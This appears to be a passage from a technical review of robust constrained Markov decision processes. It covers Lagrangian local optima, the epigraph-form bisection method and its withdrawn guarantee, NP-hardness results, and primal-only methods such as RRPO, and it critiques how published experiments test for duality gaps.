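Many Lagrangian methods first maximise over policies at a fixed multiplier and then adjust the multiplier. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy gradient can fail at the maximisation step. For every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a problem with two kernels in which the Lagrangian has a strict local optimum that is worse than the global one by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. That is about 1.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the largest possible value is 10. For a suitable threshold, this happens at the multiplier that solves the dual problem.

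The construction uses two kernels, one that is worst for the objective and one that is worst for the constraint. Near the bad policy, changing the action improves the objective under the first kernel and worsens the constraint under the second by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel and the weighted sum stays flat. A small adjustment to the problem then turns the flat point into a strict local optimum.

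The two-state system has such traps too, although its uncertainty set is rectangular. At a multiplier of 2.2, the Lagrangian is 1.756 at $x = 0$ and 1.699 at $x = 1$. Its derivative at $x = 1$ is positive, so a gradient method that starts nearby ends at $x = 1$, the worse of the two. $x = 1$ is a trap in this way for every multiplier between about 2.01 and 2.45. Between 2.45 and 3, $x = 1$ is the better endpoint and $x = 0$ is the trap.

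These traps are separate from the duality gap. A method that evaluates $D(\lambda)$ by local ascent on the Lagrangian can get stuck even if strong duality holds. It may then return a value below the true $D(\lambda)$, and that value is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the primal value.

### The epigraph form

To avoid adding conflicting gradients, Kitamura and colleagues turn the objective into another constraint. Choose a target $y$ and ask whether some policy reaches it while meeting all the thresholds. The primal value is the highest target for which the answer is yes. This is called the epigraph form of the problem. In terms of rewards, define the smallest slack of a policy as

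$$M_y(\pi) = \min\big\{\widetilde V_0(\pi) - y,\; \widetilde V_1(\pi) - c_1,\; \dots,\; \widetilde V_m(\pi) - c_m\big\}.$$

A target $y$ is attainable exactly when some policy has $M_y(\pi) \ge 0$. This condition involves no multipliers and no assumption about duality. Any policy that maximises $M_y$ at $y = P^\star$ is optimal.

The algorithm has two loops:

1. The outer loop is a bisection. It keeps an interval that contains the primal value and tests the midpoint. If the midpoint is attainable, it becomes the new lower end, and otherwise the new upper end.
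2. The inner loop tests a target by maximising $M_y$. At each step it finds the smallest slack, takes a gradient step on that value alone and projects the result back onto the set of policies.

The bisection adds few steps. In the two-state system the values lie between 0 and 2, so 11 halvings locate the primal value to within 0.001. The inner problem is also easy, because the objective's slack falls and the constraint's slack rises as $x$ grows, so the smaller of the two has a single peak. The peak value is $+0.015$ for a target of 1.65 and $-0.014$ for a target of 1.75, and the bisection converges to 1.7.

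Kitamura and colleagues prove that the outer loop tolerates errors. If the inner loop gets the smallest slack within $\epsilon_1$ of its best possible value and all value estimates are within $\epsilon_2$ of the truth, then after $K$ halvings the objective and every constraint are off by at most $2(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2) + 2^{-K}/(1-\gamma)$. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* objects that binary search works only with perfect estimates. This claim is too strong if the errors have a known bound, but with random errors a single bad estimate can permanently confine the search to the wrong half of the interval.

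### A withdrawn guarantee

The 2024 paper now opens with an erratum saying that its main result is incorrect. The result was that this algorithm finds an $\epsilon$-optimal policy with order $\epsilon^{-4}$ robust evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. It would have been the first such guarantee for robust constrained problems.

The error is in the analysis of the inner loop. The paper's Theorem 4 stated that $M_y$ has no suboptimal stationary points if every state has a positive starting probability. This is true for a single kernel and a single reward, because the gradient gives a direction of improvement unless the policy is optimal. But $M_y$ is a minimum of many such values, and where several of them tie, a point is stationary if some weighted average of their gradients gives no direction of improvement. The proof treated this average as one of the individual gradients. The erratum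 gives the counterexample that $-1$ and $1$ average to zero although neither is zero.

At the solution of the two-state problem, the gradients of the objective and the constraint point in opposite directions, so some cancellation is normal. But gradients can also cancel at bad policies.

Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik had claimed a similar result in a 2023 paper on robust MDPs without constraints. Kitamura and colleagues noticed that the earlier proof bounded a positive quantity by a negative one, and offered their own argument as the correction. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that both proofs fail and that the claim itself is false.

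Their counterexample has costs to minimise instead of rewards, a discount factor of 0.9, three states and no constraints. Under the first kernel the system moves as follows:

- Action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ from both $s_1$ and $s_2$.
- Action $a_2$ leads from $s_1$ to a costly state $s_+$, but stays in $s_2$ if the system is already there.
- State $s_+$ costs 1 per visit and leads to $s_2$.

The second kernel is the same with $s_1$ and $s_2$ swapped. The system starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each, and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1.

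A policy that always takes $a_1$ never enters $s_+$ after the start, so its cost is 0.1 under both kernels. A policy that always takes $a_2$ enters $s_+$ once from one of the two other states, so its cost is $0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.505$. Suppose this second policy instead takes $a_1$ in $s_1$ with a small probability. Under the first kernel, this delays the visit to $s_+$, and the cost falls at a rate of 0.04 per unit of probability. Under the second kernel, the system would otherwise stay in $s_1$, but $a_1$ sends it towards $s_+$, so the cost rises at a rate of 7.3. By symmetry the same happens in $s_2$, and changing both states at once raises the cost under both kernels. Every small change therefore raises the worst-case cost, although switching completely to $a_1$ would cut it by four fifths. A gradient method that starts at this policy and takes small steps stays near it.

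*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also constructs a robust problem with a suboptimal strict local minimum among randomised policies.

### How hard the problem is

One might hope for a cleverer algorithm, but Kitamura and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that none can work efficiently in general, unless P = NP. They encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a logical formula, as a robust MDP with finitely many kernels. From this they derive two results for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets:

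- If the worst case also ranges over a finite set of cost functions, finding a stationary policy within $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$ of the optimum is NP-hard. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this tolerance is 0.37. Maximising the smallest slack is a problem of this form, with one cost function for each constraint and one for the objective.
- In a robust constrained MDP, even deciding whether any stationary policy is feasible is NP-hard.

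Earlier hardness results often relied on uncertainty sets for which the worst case is itself hard to compute. Here a polynomial-time algorithm can compute a given policy's robust value and its gradients, so the hard part is finding a policy.

The second result needs at least two constraints, because the feasibility of a single constraint with a rectangular set can be checked by robust value iteration. Running it on the constraint reward finds the highest attainable robust value, which is then compared with the threshold. Neither result, as stated, limits the number of constraints, so they do not show whether optimising under a single robust constraint is already hard.

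Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions under which gradient descent on a robust cost succeeds, provided that every state has a positive starting probability. The first is that each policy has a unique worst kernel. The second is that one of the policy's worst kernels gives action values at least as bad as those of every other worst kernel, for all states and actions. This holds for a single reward with an $(s,a)$-rectangular set. Under either condition, the bound on the number of steps grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$ and contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

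Constrained problems tend to violate both conditions. When a constraint binds, the slacks of the objective and the constraint are equal at the solution, so both count as worst cases. In the two-state system their kernels are $q = 0.75$ and $q = 0.25$, so the first condition fails. The second fails because the objective favours $a_0$ and the constraint favours $a_1$, so neither set of action values is the worst throughout. A regulariser that makes the worst kernel unique for each reward would not help, because the two rewards could still have different worst kernels. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the two-state system violates both and its smallest slack still has a single peak.

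### Switching between objective and constraints

Ma and colleagues also drop the multipliers, as does *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* for long-run averages. Their method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), builds on an algorithm for known environments called CRPO, which improves the objective while all constraints hold and otherwise improves a violated constraint. RRPO adds a moving threshold $c_0$ for the objective, which records the value of an earlier feasible policy. With a tolerance $\delta$, each step falls into one of three cases:

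1. If the policy meets all thresholds to within $\delta$, including $c_0$, store it as the output and set $c_0$ to its objective value.
2. If it misses a constraint by more than $\delta$, improve that constraint's robust value.
3. If it meets the constraints but falls more than $\delta$ short of $c_0$, improve the objective.

To improve the robust value of reward $i$, the method multiplies each action probability by a factor that grows with the action's robust value, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

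$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\, Q_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The printed algorithm has a flaw in its first case, which changes $c_0$ but not the policy. The policy then meets the new threshold, so the first case applies again and the policy never changes. In the two-state system with an initial $c_0$ of zero, a run that starts at $x = 1$ would never leave it. Presumably the first case should also include a step on the objective, as CRPO does.

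The convergence theorem assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency under its worst kernel. Let $\rho$ be the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between two kernels in the set at any state-action pair. After $T$ steps, the expected loss in the objective and the constraint violation are both at most of order $1/\sqrt{T} + \rho$. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ therefore takes order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps, apart from an error proportional to $\rho$ that more steps do not reduce. Each evaluation takes order $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, so the total is order $\epsilon^{-4}$.

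The original submission did not contain the error term proportional to $\rho$. Discussion on OpenReview revealed that its proof of the convergence theorem used an upper bound on the advantage (the value of an action relative to the policy's average) that fails when the advantage is negative. The acknowledgements mention this technical error, which did not concern the example of a duality gap.

The extra term takes away much of the theorem's force, because one can achieve an error proportional to $\rho$ without any robust method. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and solve the ordinary constrained MDP for any one kernel in the set:

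1. For every policy, the value under this kernel exceeds the robust value by at most $e = \gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$. Each transition can change the expected future value by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, and discounting adds up the changes.
2. Every policy that is feasible for the robust problem is also feasible for the chosen kernel. The ordinary optimum is therefore at least the robust optimum.
3. By step 1, the ordinary solution loses at most $e$ in robust objective value and misses each robust threshold by at most $e$.

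Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a method trained only on the nominal model should have the same kind of bound. Such an error can be serious. In the two-state system, the ordinary solution for $q = 0.5$ is $x = 4/17$, and its robust constraint value is 0.057, about half of the required $1/9$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a diameter of only 0.001, $e$ is almost 10, while the largest possible value is 100. RRPO may do much better than the theorem guarantees, because it evaluates the worst cases.

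### One objective without bisection

*Efficient Policy Optimization* keeps the idea of the smallest slack but removes the search for a target. With $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and a large constant $\kappa$, the rewards version of its problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \min\Big\{\frac{\widetilde V_0(\pi) - H}{\kappa},\; \widetilde V_1(\pi) - c_1,\; \dots,\; \widetilde V_m(\pi) - c_m\Big\}.$$

The first term is never positive, and dividing by $\kappa$ keeps it from falling far below zero. It is therefore the smallest term when the policy is feasible, and the method improves the objective. When a constraint is clearly violated, its slack is the smallest term, and the method improves that constraint. Each step uses the same kind of multiplicative update as RRPO.

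The new problem is almost equivalent to the original one. The best feasible policy scores at least $-H/\kappa$, so the solution scores at least as much. Its objective value is therefore at least as high as that of the best feasible policy, and it misses no threshold by more than $H/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 50$, which the paper uses in its experiments, the solution for the two-state system has an objective value of 1.714 and misses the threshold of $1/9$ by 0.006.

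To achieve exact feasibility, the method raises every threshold by a known margin $\xi$. The paper proves that, under three restrictive assumptions, the method then finds a feasible policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after order $\epsilon^{-2}\xi^{-2}$ steps.

The assumption requires the optimal policy itself to clear every threshold by $\xi$. This is much stronger than Slater's condition, which requires only that some policy do so. If the optimal policy has this margin, all policies close to it are also feasible, so it is a local optimum of the robust objective without constraints. For an $(s,a)$-rectangular set with a positive starting probability in every state, the 2026 result of Kitamura and colleagues implies that such a local optimum is global. One could then ignore the constraints, and the duality gap would be zero. In the two-state system, the assumption fails at every threshold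 between 0 and $2/9$ because the optimal policy meets the threshold exactly.

The theorem also requires a constant $\beta < 1$ such that $\gamma P(s' \mid s,a) \le \beta P_0(s' \mid s,a)$ for every kernel $P$ in the set. The paper presents this as a condition that the nominal kernel $P_0$ should allow every transition that another kernel allows. The condition also limits how much a kernel can raise any transition probability above its nominal value, to a factor below $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this permits a relative increase of at most about 1%.

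Finally, a single policy must solve the new problem from every starting state. No policy does this in the two-state system with $\kappa = 50$. The best policy from $s_0$ is $x \approx 0.445$, but the best policy from $s_1$ is $x = 0$, because the first step from $s_1$ already earns a constraint reward of 1, far above the threshold.

A second theorem removes the margin. It allows a violation of up to $\epsilon$ and needs order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps, but its proof uses a lemma that relies on the other two assumptions. If the theorems are correct and P differs from NP, these assumptions must exclude the hard problems constructed in 2026. The paper reports that the algorithm performs well without enforcing the condition on $\beta$ or knowing $\xi$. The algorithm should work in the two-state system, because the new objective again has a single peak. The paper's claim to improve on the order $\epsilon^{-4}$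 result of Kitamura and colleagues now means little, because that result no longer stands.

### The guarantees side by side

All the methods below return a single stationary policy. The step counts show only the dependence on the accuracy $\epsilon$ and, where it matters, the margin $\xi$. Each step requires robust values for the objective and the constraints.

| Method | Policies | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Steps |
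|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped primal-dual, Wang and colleagues | Smoothly parametrised | Slater's condition, smooth gradients | Near a stationary point; violation at most $2\epsilon$ if the multiplier stays below its limit | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Epigraph form with bisection, Kitamura and colleagues | All stationary | A solver for the inner problem | Within $\epsilon$ of the optimum and of every threshold | No valid general bound; the published $\epsilon^{-4}$ is withdrawn |
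| Gradient descent on one robust cost, Kitamura and colleagues | All stationary | Every state possible at the start; a unique worst kernel or one dominant set of action values | Within $\epsilon$ of the optimum | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| RRPO, Ma and colleagues | All stationary, in softmax form | Every policy visits every state often enough | Loss and violation of order $\epsilon$ plus a term proportional to the set's diameter | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
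| Scaled smallest slack, *Efficient Policy Optimization* | All stationary | Optimal policy clears thresholds by a known $\xi$; bounded probability ratios; one policy best from every start | Feasible and within $\epsilon$ of the optimum | $\epsilon^{-2}\xi^{-2}$ |
| The same without the margin | All stationary | Bounded probability ratios; one policy best from every start | Within $\epsilon$ of the optimum; violation at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |

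## What the experiments show about the gap

The worked examples prove that a duality gap can exist, but not that it matters in the problems engineers solve. The published experiments on robust constrained problems say little about this, because most of them test something else. They make three kinds of comparison:

- Robust against non-robust training shows whether planning for the worst case pays off, which it can do with or without a gap.
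- Primal-only against primal-dual methods could reveal a gap, because only primal-dual methods rely on the Lagrangian.
- Stationary against mixed policies could also reveal a gap, because mixing closes it.

| Experiment | Methods compared | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Garnet, Frozen-Lake, Taxi | Robust, heuristic and non-robust primal-dual | Robustness |
| Ma and colleagues: gridworld, Mountain Car | RRPO and non-robust CRPO | Robustness |
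| Zhang and colleagues: car racing | Mixed policies with three levels of robustness | Robustness |
| Ma and colleagues: HalfCheetah | RRPO, robust primal-dual, robust policy gradient | Treatment of the constraint |
| Ma and colleagues: HalfCheetah, second test | RRPO and robust CRPO | One stored policy or a random draw |
| *Efficient Policy Optimization*: four finite environments | Scaled smallest slack and epigraph form | Two primal-only methods |

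### Robust against non-robust training

Wang and colleagues tested their damped primal-dual method in three environments: Garnet problems, which have random transitions and rewards; Frozen-Lake, where an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with holes; and Taxi, where a driver delivers a passenger on a 5-by-5 map. They set the contamination probability to 0.2 or 0.3. They compared the method with a non-robust primal-dual method and with the heuristic that combines robust values with an ordinary policy gradient.

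The results are curves of the robust objective and constraint values during training. The non-robust method earned the most reward but violated the robust constraint. Both robust methods satisfied it, and the one that used the true gradient earned more than the heuristic. The bands around the curves cover the 5th to 95th percentiles of 30 evaluations of each stored policy, so they show evaluation noise but not variation between training runs. All three methods use multipliers, so there is no comparison with a primal-only method.

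Frozen-Lake probably has no duality gap. The agent gets an objective reward of 20 and a constraint reward of 1 at the goal, nothing in a hole, and a random constraint reward between 0 and 1 elsewhere. If falling into a hole ends the episode, as in the standard game, a hole is the kind of fail state that Zhang and colleagues assume, and stationary policies have no gap. In Taxi, every step except a successful delivery has an objective reward of −1, while the constraint rewards are random. The worst case for the objective can therefore differ from the worst case for the constraint, so a gap is possible.

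Ma and colleagues compared RRPO with CRPO, the non-robust method it builds on, in two environments. The first is a 4-by-6 gridworld with a short route past obstacles and a longer, safer one. Hitting an obstacle or trying to leave the grid costs 1, and the expected discounted cost must stay below 0.2. During training every move succeeded, but in the test the agent slipped with probability 0.2. RRPO learned the longer route, while CRPO learned the shorter one.

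The second environment is Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each step at a speed above 0.06 incurs a cost of 1, and the limit on the discounted cost is 4. Both methods stayed within the limit under the normal gravity of 0.0025. When gravity rose to 0.003, RRPO had a much lower cost, though the paper shows this only as curves.

The robustness guarantee does not cover this test. Mountain Car is deterministic, so a change in gravity moves all the probability to a different next state. On any grid fine enough to separate the two next states, the transition kernels before and after the change are $\sqrt{2}$ apart in the 2-norm, about 7,000 times the uncertainty set's radius of 0.0002. Ma and colleagues chose this radius by hand from five candidates, because larger values made the policy too cautious and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust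 policy.

Both tests also measure reward and cost in the same shifted environment, whereas the robust problem uses a separate worst case for each. In the two-state system with a threshold of $1/9$, the best stationary policy has an objective value of 1.7 and a constraint value of 0.3 at $q = 0.75$. At $q = 0.25$ the values are 1.889 and 0.111. The robust values are therefore 1.7, from the first environment, and 0.111, from the second. In the gridworld, the same slips into obstacles hurt both the reward and the constraint, so the conflict that causes the two-state gap is probably weak there.

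### Primal-only against primal-dual methods

Ma and colleagues made this comparison in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The objective rewards forward speed, and the constraint limits energy use, measured by the squared size of the action. They trained RRPO alongside a robust primal-dual method and an unconstrained robust policy gradient, each for 2 million steps with three random seeds. The unconstrained method produced the fastest runner but exceeded the energy limit. RRPO scored higher than the primal-dual method within the limit. The paper again gives only curves, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

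We would expect this result if a gap were hurting the primal-dual method, but the settings allow other explanations. The multiplier started at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0003. If the policy constantly exceeded the limit by 1, the multiplier would need 3,000 updates to reach 1. When the multiplier changes this slowly, the method can still be far from its own solution when training ends.

The energy limit is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues call the limit of 0.25 moderate and say that it applies to the value, not to the cost of a single step. If the value is the usual discounted total with $\gamma = 0.99$, the squared action summed over the six motors must average at most 0.0025 per step, although it can reach 6. That would leave the runner almost motionless, so perhaps the code rescales the values. Energy use also depends only on the actions, so a different kernel can change it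 only by leading the policy to states where it acts differently. The worst cases for speed and energy may therefore conflict very little.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* compares the run times of its own method and the bisection method of Kitamura and colleagues. On a Garnet problem, its method took 78 seconds, while the bisection method took 290 seconds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 453 seconds at $\gamma = 0.995$. The paper claims a speed-up of at least two times at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at least three times at $\gamma = 0.995$, but the reported times for its garbage-collection environment give factors of 1.95 and 2.76, both below the claimed minimums.

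The bisection method used 10 halvings with 100 policy steps each at every discount factor. With costs between 0 and 1, ten halvings narrow the target to about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only to about 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.995$, so the search was also coarser in the longer runs. The paper also reports that in Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, only its method was feasible at test time, and that this method earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO. None of these methods uses multipliers, so the duality gap does not explain the differences between them.

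### Stationary against mixed policies

Of the experiments here, only the car-racing test of Zhang and colleagues trains mixed policies, and it does not compare them with a stationary policy. The agent sees the track as an image and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. Two constraints require it to brake enough and to drive far enough from the centre of the lane. The baseline uses a discount factor of 0.95. Two robust versions use 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to contamination probabilities of about 0.026 and 0.053.

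Each version mixes the policies from 25 rounds of the game between policy and multiplier. Zhang and colleagues then changed the car's power, inertia, braking strength or steering angle. The robust mixtures satisfied the constraints more often, and under some steering changes they also earned more reward. The charts show averages over three seeds. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds of 2 and 4 so that the baseline would meet the braking constraint and violate the other, which favours the robust versions.

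The reported duality gap of less than 0.01 measures how close the game was to equilibrium. Because the true gap is zero for mixed policies, playing more rounds can make the reported number as small as desired.

The fail state in this experiment should make the stationary gap zero as well, since it gives every policy and reward the same worst case. But that argument requires non-negative rewards, and the car receives an objective reward of −0.1 at every step. A car that stays on the track without making progress has a value of −2 at $\gamma = 0.95$, which is worse than the fail state's value of zero. The argument therefore holds exactly only for policies under which no state has a negative value.

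Ma and colleagues' second HalfCheetah test resembles a comparison between stationary and mixed policies, but it excludes the kind of mixing that helps in the two-state system. RRPO returns one stored policy, while the robust version of CRPO returns one drawn at random from its training run. As one would expect, the random draw had a much higher variance in reward. But CRPO draws only from policies that roughly satisfy the constraints. The coin in the two-state system gains its advantage by combining a policy that violates the constraint with one that satisfies it with room to spare.

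### Other explanations for the differences

A primal-dual method can get stuck at a poor policy even when there is no duality gap, and can find the best policy despite a gap. Kitamura and colleagues plot an example of gradient steps getting stuck, with two kernels, a discount factor of 0.4 and a multiplier of 1. The steps lead towards the policy that always takes the second action, although always taking the first gives a lower cost. The example involves no sampling noise or neural network.

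Errors in robust evaluation can have an effect as large as the duality gap. In the two-state system at a threshold of $1/9$, an algorithm that underestimates the constraint value by 0.011 will choose an unnecessarily strict policy and lose about 0.027 in objective value, which equals the gap. Using a neural network can also introduce a gap, because a restricted policy class can have one even in a known environment.

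Three seeds are also too few to detect a small difference. If the final reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error of the difference between two methods with three runs each is about 8%, which is more than the 7.7% gap in the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each method would need about 14 runs for that gap to be twice the standard error, and about 310 runs for the 1.6% gap at $\gamma = 0.5$. The 14% loss from deploying the Lagrangian's feasible choice would need only about four runs per method, but that loss depends on the algorithm as well as the problem.

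### A test that would isolate the gap

Measuring the gap requires knowing both the primal and the dual value. Ma and colleagues calculate both only for their two-state example, at a threshold that no policy can meet. Like Wang and colleagues, they plot the values of trained policies in the test environments, but these need not equal the primal or the dual value.

Both values are easy to compute in small problems. Suppose the agent has a real choice in only two states, with two actions in each, and the uncertainty set is rectangular:

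1. Vary the two action probabilities in steps of 0.001 and calculate the robust objective and constraint values of each policy. This gives about a million policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$, every stationary policy's robust values are within 0.004 of those of some policy on the grid.
2. For each threshold, take the highest objective value among the policies that meet it. This is the primal value, up to the grid error. The concave envelope of the resulting frontier gives the dual value, so one set of evaluations is enough for all thresholds.
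3. Run primal-dual and primal-only methods on the same problems, with exact robust values and many seeds, and compare their final policies with the primal value. Include the best mixed policy as well.
4. Repeat the test with narrower uncertainty sets, and with constraint rewards that have the same worst kernel as the objective.

If the duality gap explains the difference between the methods, that difference should disappear when the uncertainty set contains only one kernel or when the same kernel is the worst case for all rewards and policies. It should also change with the calculated gap as the threshold varies. A difference that stays the same points to step sizes, local optima or some other property of the algorithms.

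The prediction about narrower sets is not limited to the two-state system. Let $\rho$ be the diameter of the uncertainty set in total variation, and let $e = \gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$ be the bound from the previous section on the difference between ordinary and robust values. For one constraint, the argument is as follows:

1. Choose any kernel in the set. Robust values cannot exceed the ordinary values under this kernel, so the robust dual value is at most the ordinary dual value, which equals the ordinary primal value.
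2. Now raise the threshold by $e$ and take the best policy for the chosen kernel, assuming that the stricter problem still satisfies Slater's condition. This policy meets the original robust threshold, and its robust objective value is at most $e$ below its ordinary one.
3. Raising the threshold lowers the ordinary primal value by at most $\lambda e$, where $\lambda$ is an optimal multiplier for the stricter problem. The duality gap is therefore at most $(1+\lambda)e$.

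The bound is loose. In the two-state system with $q$ between 0.49 and 0.51, it is 0.08, while the largest gap is 0.0008. But it still implies that the gap goes to zero as the uncertainty set shrinks, as long as the multiplier stays bounded.

Ma and colleagues could easily run a similar check in HalfCheetah by repeating the comparison with an uncertainty radius of zero instead of 0.001. If RRPO kept the same advantage over the primal-dual method, the gap caused by robustness could not be the reason for it.
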